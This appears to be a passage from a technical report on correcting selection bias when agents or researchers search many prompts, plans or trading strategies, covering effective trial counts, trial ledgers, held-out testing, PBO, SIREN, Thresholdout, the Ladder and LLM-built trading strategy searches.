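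Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every private score permanently and limiting each company to perhaps three private models at a time. They also reported that only a few favored companies knew about private testing. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that private testing was open to everyone. But Arena publishes results only for publicly available models, so an outsider who wants to correct a released model's score still doesn't know how many versions the company tested.

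### Effective numbers of trials

Even a complete count of trials can overstate how much luck affects a search's result, because similar plans tend to be lucky on the same cases. The effective number of trials is the number of independent trials that would produce as much luck as the correlated trials that were run. Analysts have several ways to estimate it, which can give very different results.

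The simplest is Kish's formula, from survey sampling. If N trials have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, it gives

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For 20 trials with a correlation of 0.5, Kish's formula gives 20/10.5, or about 1.9 effective trials. The best of two independent scores is only 0.56 standard errors too high on average, so by this count luck would have added little to the best score.

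The formula is correct for a different question. The average of N equally correlated scores has a variance of (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N, in squared standard errors, and N_eff is the number of independent scores whose average would be equally precise. The luck of a winner depends on the maximum. To find it, split each plan's error into a part that all the plans share, Z, and a part of its own, eᵢ:

εᵢ = √ρ Z + √(1 − ρ) eᵢ.

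The shared part raises or lowers every score equally and averages zero, so it adds nothing to the expected maximum. The expected maximum is therefore √(1 − ρ) times that of N independent draws. For 20 trials at a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.707 × 1.87, or 1.32 standard errors, about what six or seven independent trials would produce. This is the 9-point inflation given earlier for the best of 20 equal plans, whereas Kish's formula implies less than 4 points.

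Other methods use the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. If pᵢ is the share of the variation in direction i, the participation ratio is 1/Σpᵢ², and the effective rank is exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ). Both equal the number of trials, N, when the trials are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are all copies of one another.

| Method | 20 trials, correlation 0.5 | 20 trials, correlation 0.9 | 1,000 trials, correlation 0.5 |
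|---|---|---|---|
| Kish | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Participation ratio | 3.5 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Effective rank | 8.1 | 1.8 | 63 |
| Independent trials with the same expected maximum | 6.6 | 2.1 | 56 |

Kish's figure can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 at a correlation of 0.5, while the expected maximum keeps growing with the number of trials. Effective rank comes closest in all three columns, but it isn't designed for maximums either, and it can be too high or too low.

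All of these methods agree when the plans are exact copies in unrelated groups of equal size. If 20 plans are 10 pairs of copies, each method gives 10, the correct count. When the groups differ in size, the formulas give counts that are too low. If one plan appears 10 times alongside 10 unrelated plans, there are 11 distinct plans, but Kish's formula and the participation ratio both give about 3.6, and effective rank gives about 6.3. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) simulates the extreme case of a single group, with 500 identical strategies that have no skill. Its method estimated an effective number of 1.00 and predicted the observed inflation to within 3%, while the prediction from the raw count was more than four times too high. A search can remove exact copies, but an agent's plans are usually only partly correlated.

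Another weakness of Kish's formula is that positive and negative correlations cancel in the average. That may be why Gençay's hundred-candidate searches had a Kish number of 10 to 32 but an effective rank of only 6 to 8, whereas in the table the Kish number is lower than the effective rank.

López de Prado and Lewis object to using a single average correlation because trials usually fall into groups. Variants of one trading strategy resemble each other but have little in common with variants of another. Their method finds these groups and counts each as one trial. It converts the correlation ρ between each pair of strategies' returns into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), then groups strategies whose distances to all the others are similar. To choose the number of groups, it scores each strategy by (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the strategy's average distance to its own group and b is its average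 distance to the nearest other group. Scores are close to 1 when the groups are compact and well separated.

Counting each family of plans as one trial ignores the luck involved in choosing the best plan within each family. Suppose 20 plans form four families of five, and their scores have a correlation of 0.7 within a family and none between families. Clustering would give a count of four trials, but the best of the 20 scores is about as inflated as the best of 11 independent scores.

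The count also depends on which data the method uses. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* applies an eigenvalue method to the settings that a search tried, not to the resulting returns. Similarity between settings is only a rough guide to whether their results reflect the same luck, because two very different settings can produce nearly the same trades and a small change in one setting can produce quite different trades.

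The effective number of independent plans depends on what it is used for. With 20 plans at a correlation of 0.5, the expected best score matches that of six or seven independent plans, but the threshold for a 5% test matches that of about 13. An analyst who has every plan's result on every case doesn't need an effective number, and can instead resample cases while keeping all the plans' results on each case together, as the Reality Check does. If only the number of plans is known, the analyst should use the full count, which errs on the strict side when correlated errors are the only complication.

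### Combining several selected signals

A search can be much larger than its trial count suggests if the reported plan combines several winners. In finance, a signal is a measurement used to rank shares, such as profit relative to price, and many funds combine several. If k uncorrelated signals have t-ratios t₁ to t_k, the t-ratio of an equally weighted combination is

t = (t₁ + … + t_k) / √k.

Combining five signals that each have an unremarkable t-ratio of 1 gives a t-ratio of 2.24, which passes an ordinary 5% test.

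*Backtesting Strategies Based on Multiple Signals* (Novy-Marx, 2015) shows that selection can inflate a backtest result even when a researcher discards no signals. Researchers usually decide whether to buy shares with high or low values of a signal by checking which made money in the past. This makes every signal's t-ratio positive, so a worthless signal has an average t-ratio of 0.80. A strategy that combines ten worthless signals has an average t-ratio of about 2.5.

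Discarding the weak signals makes the problem far worse. Novy-Marx calculated how many single signals a researcher would have to test before facing the same 5% threshold as someone who combines the best few with equal weights.

| Signals tried | Best 2 combined | Best 3 combined | Best 5 combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57 | 164 | 426 |
| 20 | 227 | 1,250 | 12,000 |
| 50 | 1,360 | 17,500 | 900,000 |
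| 100 | 5,220 | 128,000 | 23.3 million |

As a rough rule, combining the best k of n signals is almost as bad as choosing the single best of nᵏ, because the choices multiply. For example, splitting 20 signals into three groups and taking the best of each means choosing among about 300 combinations. For the best 3 of 20, the rule gives 8,000 trials instead of 1,250, but the required t-ratio rises slowly with the number of trials, so it changes only from 4.1 to 4.5. Counting only the 20 signals would give a required t-ratio of about 3.0.

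Using random numbers as signals for real American share returns from 1993 to 2014 gave similar results. The threshold for the best 3 of 20 was even higher, at almost 5, because real returns have more extreme values than the normal distribution. Novy-Marx recommends testing each signal separately and combining only those that pass.

An agent does something similar when it scores 20 forecasting methods on the same questions and averages the forecasts of the best three. If the agent instead merges the three best instructions into one prompt and runs that prompt again, luck carries over less directly. The new run has its own random errors, but luck from the choice of cases can remain. In both cases, the report should include the number of components scored and the number combined.

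### A ledger that an outsider can check

A trial ledger is a complete record, kept automatically, of every trial a search performed. For the corrections to work, it needs to contain:

- the exact candidate, including its prompt, model version and settings, in a form that someone else can run;
- the identity of the selection set, and the result on every case or the return in every period;
- every run and its seed, including partial scores and crashes;
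- the components of any combined candidate, with their separate scores;
- proposals rejected before scoring, listed apart from the trials;
- the rule for choosing the winner, and when the developer fixed it.

Results for individual cases matter because an average can't show which plans succeeded and failed together. The exact candidate matters because it may be needed for a later test. In one campaign in *Hard to Fool*, Zhang had kept the specification of a winning trading rule in a temporary file, which was gone by the time of the final test. Zhang rebuilt the rule and confirmed that it reproduced the recorded Sharpe ratio to six decimal places.

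An outsider needs to know that the ledger is unaltered and complete. Alterations are easier to detect than omissions. In Zhang's system, each record contains a hash of the one before it, a short code computed from that record's contents, so editing or deleting a record breaks the chain. A developer could still alter a record and rebuild the whole chain, so an outside party should receive the latest hash at regular intervals. Gençay adds a replay program that recomputes every threshold and decision from the recorded scores and requires an exact match. The program catches altered decisions, but it can't detect a search that the developer never recorded.

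The best protection against missing trials is to give the agent only one way to obtain a score and to record each use of it in the ledger. The developer may still have run searches elsewhere. Bills from model providers offer a partial check on this, and *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* keeps a separate ledger of model spending for its own trials. Gençay compared the recorded costs with the providers' bills, which came to about $160 for the whole project. A hundred-candidate search with GPT-4.1 cost about $1.80, so an unrecorded one would change the total by about 1%.

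Having someone other than the developer hold the selection cases and do the scoring is a stronger arrangement, because the developer then cannot score a candidate in secret or delete the record. This works only if the developer has no copy of the cases, which rules out most public benchmarks. Chatbot Arena already collects the votes for every private model it hosts, so it could publish the number of versions tested beside each released model's rating.

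## Held-out evaluation and the probability of overfitting

The winning plan's score needs correcting because it comes from the same cases used to select the plan. If a company freezes the plan and tests it once on cases that played no part in the search, the result is right on average, however many plans the agent tried.

### One fresh test, and then a second

On fresh cases, the winner w scores θ_w + ε′, where ε′ is the noise from those cases. The search favored plans that were lucky on the old cases, but that luck doesn't carry over to the new ones, so ε′ averages zero whichever plan won. In the example with unequal plans, winners average 76% on the selection set and would average 65.5% on 200 fresh cases. The ordinary 95% confidence interval for the fresh score, about ±6.6 points, needs no adjustment for the search.

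The company must freeze everything that affects the plan's behavior, including the prompt, the model version and the settings. If it edits the plan after seeing the result, the edited plan is a new candidate and the fresh cases have become part of the selection set.

Suppose the company dislikes the result, runs four more plans on the same 200 cases and adopts the best of the five. If all five have a true success rate of 60%, the best should score about 64%. The earlier formulas can correct for this with N = 5, because only five plans were tested on these cases. But they assume the five plans existed before anyone saw a held-out result. When each result guides the design of the next plan, the error can be far larger.

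Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this on data with nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label as random as a coin toss. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on the reused holdout and 50% on fresh data.

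Each attribute contributes very little to this error. On the holdout, a chosen attribute is shifted towards the correct label by about 0.015 of its standard deviation. Across 500 attributes, these shifts add up to 7.6, against random variation of about 22, which is enough to get 63% of the labels right. The best of 10,000 unrelated random classifiers would score only about 52%, so counting the attributes as trials and applying the deflation formula would have missed most of the error.

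### Single holdouts, walk-forward tests and repeated splits

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues object to relying on a single holdout in finance in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2014). Researchers already know how markets behaved in the held-out years and may have designed the strategy accordingly. Short holdouts are also too noisy, and one rule of thumb requires at least 1,000 observations, or about 20 years for a strategy that trades weekly. Holding out the latest data leaves the most relevant period out of the design, while holding out the earliest data means testing the strategy on the least relevant period.

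They also object that a holdout doesn't account for the number of trials. A single test of a frozen plan doesn't need to, but the objection is correct if a researcher keeps trying strategies until one passes.

Holding out cases leaves fewer for choosing the plan. If the company has 100 cases for its 20 unequal plans, choosing with all 100 gives a plan with an average true rate of 66.7%. Choosing with 50 and holding out the other 50 gives 65.5%, so getting an unbiased forecast lowers the chosen plan's average true rate by about 1.2 points. That forecast has a standard error of 6.7 points. The shrinkage formula would have a typical error of about 4 points using only the 50 selection cases, but unlike a held-out test, it requires the company to know how much the plans' true rates vary.

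Walk-forward testing suits data with dates. An analyst might choose a strategy using data from 2018 to 2020 and test it on 2021, then choose again using data through 2021, test on 2022, and repeat this for later years. Each test year comes after the data used to make the choice, as it would for a real investor. The chosen strategy can change each year, so the combined result describes the selection procedure more than the latest strategy. The test also covers only one sequence of events, and the earliest choices use the least data. If the analyst adjusts the procedure after seeing the result and runs it again, every test year becomes selection data. The same design works for an agent's dated tasks, such as customer requests sorted by month, and shows whether plans chosen on old requests still work as requests change.

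An evaluator can split the same cases many times, each time choosing a candidate on one part and testing it on the other, and then average the results. This reduces the effect of one lucky or unlucky split. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 64 programming tasks to compare 18 settings for how randomly a model samples its output. With a single split, errors above and below a reference value nearly cancelled, averaging only 0.1 points, but the typical error in either direction was 4.3 points. Averaging over repeated splits cut the typical error to 1.9 points.

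Repeating the splits adds no information beyond the cases themselves. Random splits can also mislead when neighboring cases are similar, as with consecutive trading days or several complaints about one faulty product. The test part then contains near-copies of the cases used to make the choice.

### How cross-validation estimates PBO

Repeated splits can also test whether choosing the top scorer is better than choosing at random. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the probability that the top scorer on the selection set ranks at or below the median candidate on held-out data. If selection is useless, PBO should be about 50%. Bailey and colleagues estimate it with combinatorially symmetric cross-validation (CSCV).

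1. Arrange the results in a table with a row for each period and a column for each trial.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, keeping neighboring rows together.
3. List every way to choose half of the blocks. With 16 blocks there are 16!/(8! × 8!) = 12,870 ways, which the paper misprints as 12,780.
4. For each choice, find the trial with the best score on the chosen half. Rank that trial among all N on the other half, from 1 for the worst to N for the best.
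5. Divide the rank by N + 1 to get the relative rank, ω, and calculate its logit, ln(ω/(1 − ω)).
6. PBO is the share of splits in which the logit is zero or negative.

The logit is zero when the winner ranks exactly in the middle on the held-out half, and positive when it ranks higher. Dividing by N + 1 instead of N keeps ω below 1, so the logit is always finite. The method uses each half of the data once for choosing and once for testing, so both steps always use the same amount of data. Splitting four years of daily returns into 16 blocks makes each block one quarter long, which preserves most short-term patterns.

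For an agent, the blocks can be families of tasks. For example, a company might test five customer-service plans on 20 cases from each of four families.

| Plan | Refunds | Billing | Deliveries | Repairs | Total of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 49 |
| B | 14 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 54 |
| C | 10 | 12 | 17 | 16 | 55 |
| D | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 47 |
| E | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 42 |

Four blocks give six splits.

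| Families used to choose | Winner | Successes there, of 40 | Held-out successes, of 40 | Held-out rank, of 5 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds, billing | A | 33 | 16 | 1 | −1.61 |
| Deliveries, repairs | C | 33 | 22 | 2 | −0.69 |
| Refunds, deliveries | B | 28 | 26 | 4 | 0.69 |
| Billing, repairs | C | 28 | 27 | 4 | 0.69 |
| Refunds, repairs | B | 27 | 27 | 4 | 0.69 |
| Billing, deliveries | C | 29 | 26 | 4 | 0.69 |

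Two of the six logits are negative, so PBO is 33%. Both come from splits that put the two money-related families on one side and the two physical ones on the other. Plan A is good at refunds and billing and poor at everything else, so the company would regret choosing it based on those two families alone. If the company had instead assigned the 80 cases to blocks at random, every block would contain a similar mix of tasks, and the result would mostly hide this weakness. Random blocks only test whether a winner does well on new cases from the same mix, so testing whether it also does well on other kinds of task requires blocks made of task families.

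### How far to trust a PBO figure

Bailey and colleagues tried CSCV on 100 simulated strategies with 1,000 days of returns. PBO was close to 100% when every strategy had a Sharpe ratio of zero, 70% to 80% when one had a ratio of 1, and 10% to 20% when one had a ratio of 2. The first figure is so high because they adjusted each series to make its Sharpe ratio over the whole history exactly zero, which forced any strategy with a good first half to have a bad second half. Without this adjustment, the two halves of an unskilled strategy's history are independent, and PBO averages about 50%. Their search over 8,800 trading rules on random prices, described earlier, gave a more typical 55%. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, PBO fell to 13%.

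"The Probability of Backtest Overfitting" reports a standard error of less than half a percentage point for a PBO estimate from 16 blocks. That calculation treats the 12,870 splits as independent, but they all reuse the same 16 blocks, so the true uncertainty is much larger.

They also suggest rejecting a strategy when PBO is above 5%, which is too strict for most agent searches. In the example with 20 unequal plans and 50 cases, PBO would be about 35%, even though the winner is on average 5.5 points better than a typical plan. PBO is this high partly because CSCV chooses each winner using only 25 of the 50 cases. A winner chosen using all 50 would rank at or below the median on 50 fresh cases only about a quarter of the time. With 200 cases per plan, PBO would be about 15%.

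Because PBO uses only ranks, it can't show whether every candidate is poor. If each plan in the customer-service table had eight fewer successes in every family, the best plan's overall success rate would drop from 69% to 29%, but the ranks and PBO would stay the same. Bailey and colleagues also calculate how often the winner loses money on the held-out half, and warn that this can be frequent even when PBO is near zero. For an agent, the equivalent is how often the winner falls below the baseline. PBO can also be high when all the candidates are equally good, because the winner's held-out rank is then random, even though any of them would be a sound choice.

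PBO depends heavily on which trials are in the table. Leaving out the two weakest plans, D and E, would raise it from 33% to 100%, because each winner would then rank last or exactly in the middle of the remaining three. Adding five plans that always fail would lower it to zero. Bailey and colleagues warn against adding trials that are doomed to fail, and state that hiding trials makes overfitting look less likely. In this example, hiding D and E makes it look more likely, so the direction of the error depends on which trials are missing.

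An agent that improves a plan over many rounds is running a guided search. For such searches, Bailey and colleagues recommend including only the final result of each search as a column, not the intermediate steps. However, if the agent saw its scores on all the blocks while writing the plans, neither half of the data is held out. CSCV then tests only the last choice among finished plans and misses any overfitting that occurred while the agent wrote them. Bailey and colleagues also warn against choosing strategies by their effect on PBO, since the search would then overfit PBO too.

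### Keeping every plan that might be the best

The model confidence set, which Peter Hansen and his co-authors introduced in 2011, is a group of candidates that should include the best one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. To build it, the evaluator starts with all the candidates and tests whether they could be equally good. If the test rejects this, the evaluator removes the worst candidate and repeats the test on the rest. In the customer-service example, plans B and C are one success apart out of 80, so the evaluator would keep both instead of naming a single winner. PBO might lead the company to distrust its choice, but the confidence set would show which plans the data can't separate.

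Aparicio and López de Prado (2018), in *How hard is it to pick the right model?*, tested the method on simulated trading strategies and concluded that it was not robust to multiple testing. It also needed a very strong signal to identify the better strategies, with Sharpe ratios that investors rarely see. (They put the ratio of the American S&P 500 share index at 0.38 for 1996 to 2014, and note that even the best hedge funds usually average below 2.)

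A large set is the right answer when the data can't distinguish the candidates, so the need for a strong signal is not necessarily a fault. Their simulated strategies were also independent, and they acknowledge that the method needs less data when results are correlated, because the differences between candidates are less noisy. An agent's plans usually have correlated results because they run on the same cases, so the method may work better for them. The multiple-testing problem is more serious, since an agent can easily add hundreds of candidates.

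### SIREN: scoring a shortlist after the search

Zhang and colleagues developed SIREN (Selection-aware Inference for Repeated-split Evaluation) to report a score and a confidence interval after a search over prompts or programs.

1. Freeze a shortlist of K prompts from the search, and set aside a pool of M benchmark items that the search never used.
2. Divide the pool at random into a scoring part and a held-out part of equal size.
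3. Calculate each prompt's mean score on the scoring part, s_k, and give the prompt a weight of q_k = exp(s_k/c) / Σ exp(s_j/c), where the sum covers the whole shortlist.
4. Calculate the prompts' mean scores on the held-out part, t_k, and combine them into a weighted average, Σ q_k t_k.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten different splits and average the results.

The constant c, called the temperature, controls how strongly the weights favor the best prompt. When c is very small, nearly all the weight goes to the top-scoring prompt. The result is the expected score of a system that picks one prompt at random, using the weights as probabilities.

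This soft selection makes the confidence interval easier to calculate. If SIREN took the top scorer instead (hard selection), a single item could change the winner when two prompts are nearly tied, and the estimate would jump. In simulations of near ties, 95% intervals contained the true value 89.8% of the time with hard selection and 93.7% to 96.0% of the time with soft selection.

The interval comes from a bootstrap over items. An item affects the estimate directly when it is in the held-out part, and indirectly when it is in the scoring part, where it shifts the weights. SIREN adds up both effects over the ten splits to get one number per item, ψᵢ, using the derivative of the weights for the indirect effect. It then draws a random number zᵢ from the standard normal distribution for each item and calculates

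G = (1/√M) Σ zᵢ(ψᵢ − ψ̄),

where ψ̄ is the average of the ψᵢ. Repeating the draw 2,000 times shows how much the estimate would vary with a different pool of items, and the search doesn't have to run again. SIREN uses the same zᵢ for every model and search budget, which preserves the correlation between results on the same item. This allows a single set of intervals to cover many comparisons at once.

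### What the MMLU-Pro results measure

Zhang and colleagues applied SIREN to eleven open-weight models answering mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. The prompts came from random search and from DSPy, a toolkit that optimizes programs built on language models. The models, subjects, prompt methods and four search budgets made 176 combinations. The table shows how far each reported score was from the reference value on average, in percentage points.

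| Subject and search method | Winner's score on the whole pool | Top scorer, one split | Top scorer, ten splits | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +1.48 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.37 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.73 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.43 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

SIREN was within 0.2 points of the reference in all four rows. The differences also affected decisions about whether the tuned prompts beat the default. The winner's score led to the same conclusion as the reference in 109 of the 176 combinations, and SIREN did in 167.

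But the reference follows SIREN's own soft-selection rule, which puts the other methods at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 1, which makes the weights on the prompts nearly equal, so part of each gap is the real advantage of using the best prompt.

The ten-split column roughly shows how large the advantage is. That method takes the top scorer but tests it on items not used to choose it, so selection inflation can't explain its 2.25-point gap in the first row. Most of the gap must be the difference between using the best prompt and using a near-average of the shortlist. The whole-pool score is another 0.8 points higher. In the other three rows the additional gap is 0.7 to 0.9 points, which is a better estimate of the inflation than the full gap of 1.0 to 3.1 points.

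Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and also compare each method with a target that follows that method's own rule. Against these targets, the typical error was 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both were right about the default in 165 combinations. This comparison has the opposite weakness, because its "fresh" data are random redraws from the observed results and it treats each prompt's observed average as its true score. Any luck in those averages counts as real quality, so the comparison can't detect the inflation that luck causes.

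A separate simulation avoids both problems by making every candidate equally good, so that hard and soft selection have the same true score. With 50 candidates and 500 items, the winner's score was 4.3 points too high, and its 95% interval contained the true value only 49% of the time, compared with 94% for SIREN's interval.

SIREN treats the completed search as fixed, so it doesn't directly estimate the procedure-level target, θ(B), which averages over many searches. To compare SIREN's estimate with θ(B), Zhang and colleagues reran one search on law questions ten times, using five development samples. The soft-selection score from the first run was 0.47 points below the average true performance of the prompts that the ten searches returned. The 95% interval for that difference ran from −3.0 to +1.9 points, too wide to show that the two quantities are practically the same.

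A company that plans to deploy one prompt can simply choose it with the search data and test it once on the whole separate pool. SIREN is more useful when the company also wants to use the pool to compare the shortlisted prompts. The company should then set the temperature low enough for the soft rule to resemble the choice it will make.

### Asking a holdout more than one question

Sometimes an agent needs feedback from held-out data during its search. Dwork and colleagues designed a reusable holdout, called Thresholdout, in which a program controls all access to the held-out data. When an analyst submits a candidate, the program compares its average scores on the training and held-out data. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as four points, the program returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two scores are close. If they differ by more, it returns the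 held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The program also adds noise to the threshold, and it stops answering when the budget runs out.

The noise ensures that replacing any one held-out case barely changes the probability of any answer, a property called differential privacy. The answers therefore contain little information about individual cases, and an analyst can't use them to build a candidate that fits those cases.

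Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true score until the budget runs out, no matter how the analyst chooses the questions. The required number of held-out cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but much faster with the number of failures the budget allows. The proof also has very large constants, so answering 100 questions to within five points with 95% confidence requires about 5.5 million held-out cases under their theorem, even with a budget of one failure. For 100 plans fixed in advance, a standard bound requires about 1,700.

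In practice the method can work with far less data. Dwork and colleagues repeated their coin-toss experiment with a four-point threshold and much less noise than the proof requires. With 10,000 held-out examples, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result, although its reported accuracy could still be off by up to four points. When they gave 20 of the attributes a real connection to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

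Giving the agent less feedback reduces the amount of held-out data needed. Suppose a program reports only "pass" or "fail" and shuts down after the first pass. Until then, the agent has seen only failures, so its next plan can't depend on any other detail of the held-out cases. A Bonferroni correction for the number of attempts is therefore valid, even though the agent responds to every result. With 200 held-out cases, a 60% baseline and up to 20 attempts, the pass mark would be about 70%. SparseValidate, a second method from Dwork and colleagues, extends this reasoning to longer exchanges by counting the possible sequences of results.

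### The Ladder

Public leaderboards usually show an exact score for every entry. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a participant can use these scores to move up the leaderboard without learning anything about the task. The participant submits many sets of random answers to the same yes-or-no questions, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 random submissions, the combined entry should score about 61% on the leaderboard and 50% on any other questions. The best single random submission would score only about 53% on the leaderboard. The competition site Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which is far too precise to prevent this.

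The Ladder shows a new score only if that score beats the participant's previous best by more than a fixed step, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. With a step of five points, the score can improve only about 20 times between 0% and 100%, so there are few enough possible feedback histories for a proof to cover them all.

Blum and Hardt prove that with k submissions and n hidden cases, the error in the Ladder's displayed best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however participants use the feedback. On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack can produce an error on the order of √(k/n). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log(k)/n), the rate at which ordinary selection inflation grows. The Ladder therefore limits the harm from feedback, but its top score is still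 the best of many noisy scores and needs a correction or a fresh test.

This guarantee also requires a lot of data, roughly 280,000 hidden cases for 100 submissions and an error of at most five points with 95% confidence. Blum and Hardt also offer a practical version that sets the step automatically. A new entry must beat the old best by one standard error of the difference between them, calculated on the same cases. They describe this rule as mainly heuristic because it doesn't correct for repeated tests, but its scores had only a small bias when they simulated the attack.

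They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, and no entry in the top ten moved more than two places. That competition had little overfitting, so the test shows that the Ladder did little harm to the rankings, but not that it prevents overfitting.

The main drawback is that participants receive no new score unless their entries improve by more than the required step. An agent then can't tell whether its latest plan was slightly better than the old one or much worse, and a series of small real improvements may stay hidden until together they exceed the step.

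The guarantee also assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of hidden cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A company that gives 20 cooperating agents separate access to the same held-out set could therefore need about 20 times as many cases.

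## Corrections applied to trading strategies found by language models

Gencay evaluated the same searches with the deflated Sharpe ratio, PBO and a held-out test, which often gave conflicting results. The best strategy from the largest search had a nearly perfect PBO, but it fell short of the usual threshold for the deflated Sharpe ratio and made almost no money on the later, held-out data.

### How the searches worked

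The language model built a strategy from the fixed menu by calling tools that added a feature (such as a share's return over the past year), combined features into a signal, and chose one of several approved ways to turn the signal into holdings. Software checked every call and returned an error if, for example, a feature didn't exist, so the model could try again. In a comparison run without these checks, all 60 of the model's proposals had invalid names or settings.

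Most of the searches covered 453 large American companies, but a strategy could trade only the 200 most heavily traded at the time. These searches used data from 2017 to 2021, and Gencay kept 2022 to 2025 for the final test. Gencay charged each trade a commission of 0.01%, a spread of 0.02% and a fee that grew with the size of the order, plus 0.5% a year for borrowing shares to bet against them. A separate search covered 39 exchange-traded funds (ETFs) holding shares, bonds, commodities and currencies, using data from 2007 to 2016 for the search and 2017 to 2025 for the test.

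The list of companies is recent, so it omits most firms that had already failed. Gencay argues that this makes the strategies look better than they are, a bias in the opposite direction to the study's mostly negative findings. The effect is probably largest for strategies that buy shares after a fall, because the list leaves out many shares that never recovered.

### One discovery under every measure

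GPT-4.1's hundred-candidate search produced a ledger of 102 trials. Its best strategy ranked shares monthly by their recent price change and by whether their trading volume was unusual, then bet that those price changes would reverse. From 2017 to 2021 it had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding the shares in equal amounts.

The deflation threshold for this search was a Sharpe ratio of 1.21. The strategy exceeded it by 0.48, about 1.1 standard errors for a five-year history, which gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) was 0.01. In the four held-out years, the Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18 and the strategy returned 4.7%, while holding the shares returned 40.8%.

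The deflated ratio fell short of 0.95, but requiring 0.95 is much stricter than a 5% test. If none of the 102 strategies had any skill and their errors were independent, the best would reach 1.69 in fewer than 1% of searches, so this strategy would have passed a Bonferroni correction. The trials were also correlated, and Gençay's later study of similar searches found that using an effective number of trials would lower the threshold by 0.19 to 0.36. A reduction of that size would put this strategy's deflated ratio between about 0.93 and 0.97.

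Passing would not have made 1.69 a good forecast. A threshold of 1.21 for 102 trials implies that the trials' Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.48. Noise alone would produce about 0.45 over five years, so only about 12% of the variance would reflect real differences. If the average candidate had a ratio of zero, the shrinkage formula would then forecast about 0.2 for the winner. This is close to the actual 0.18 partly by coincidence, since Gencay doesn't report the average and shared errors would make the real differences larger than estimated here. But the calculation shows that a score can be too high for luck to explain easily and still predict future returns very poorly.

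The held-out figure also has a wide 95% confidence interval, from −0.80 to 1.14, so the strategy might have had a modest real advantage in those years or none. The interval doesn't show whether the 2017–2021 result was mostly luck or a real pattern that later ended.

Another system that trades with language models shows how much the deflated ratio depends on the trial count. *Track or Follow?* (2026) reports a ratio of 0.41 when it counts all 73 registered trials and 0.66 when it counts only the two headline candidates. Neither figure passes, but the second alone would make the evidence look considerably better than it was.

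### Why the measures disagreed

The table gives the winner of each of Gencay's searches. A dash marks a figure that the study doesn't give.

| Search | Trials | Sharpe ratio in search | Deflated ratio | PBO | Held-out Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, shares | 102 | 1.69 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, shares | 80 or more | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.51 | −0.33 |
| GPT-4.1, shares, one idea with varied settings | 21 | −0.80 | 0.001 | 0.11 | −0.75 |
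| GPT-4.1, shares, five short searches | 18 each | – | 0.15 to 0.29 | – | 0.59 to 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1, ETFs | 20 | 0.37 | – | 0.80 | −0.23 |

PBO uses only ranks, and Gencay notes that most of the other candidates in the first search lost money, so the winner could easily stay above the median without being good. Those losses may have persisted because of trading costs, since a strategy that trades too often loses money in almost any period. The third row is a clearer case, because every version of that idea may have been poor. Its PBO of 0.11 shows only that the best version in one half of the data usually ranked above the median in the other half.

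The cross-validation behind PBO also used only the search years, 2017–2021. Each split divided blocks from those years into two halves, so a strategy would rank high in both if it was lucky throughout the five years or exploited a real pattern that ended in 2021. Gencay writes that the winner kept its rank out of sample, but this refers to the splits within the search years. The study doesn't rank the other candidates on 2022–2025.

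Gencay presents the ETF search as a success for PBO. The PBO of 0.80 came from the search data alone, and the winning strategy lost 21% on the held-out years. However, a Sharpe ratio of 0.37 over ten years is only about 1.2 standard errors above zero, so the strategy would have failed an ordinary significance test with no correction. Of the four searches with a PBO figure, the one with the worst held-out Sharpe ratio had the second-lowest PBO. Four searches are too few to assess PBO as a predictor, and Gencay acknowledges that the PBO estimate is coarse with only about 20 candidates.

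The five short searches were independent repetitions of the procedure. All five winners made money on the held-out data, with returns of 26% to 33%, even though their deflated ratios were far below 0.95. A deflated ratio below 0.5 means the winner scored below the threshold, and with 18 trials over five years, noise alone would set that threshold at about 0.83. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 would usually score less than that. The low deflated ratios therefore show that the search data couldn't establish an advantage, but the strategies may still have one.

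The held-out profits were also weak evidence. Over four years, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.5, so none of the five strategies had a ratio clearly above zero, and holding the shares gave a similar ratio of 0.60. The five profits were not independent confirmations either, because all five strategies were variants of one idea, betting on price moves after a rise in volatility, and three were nearly identical.

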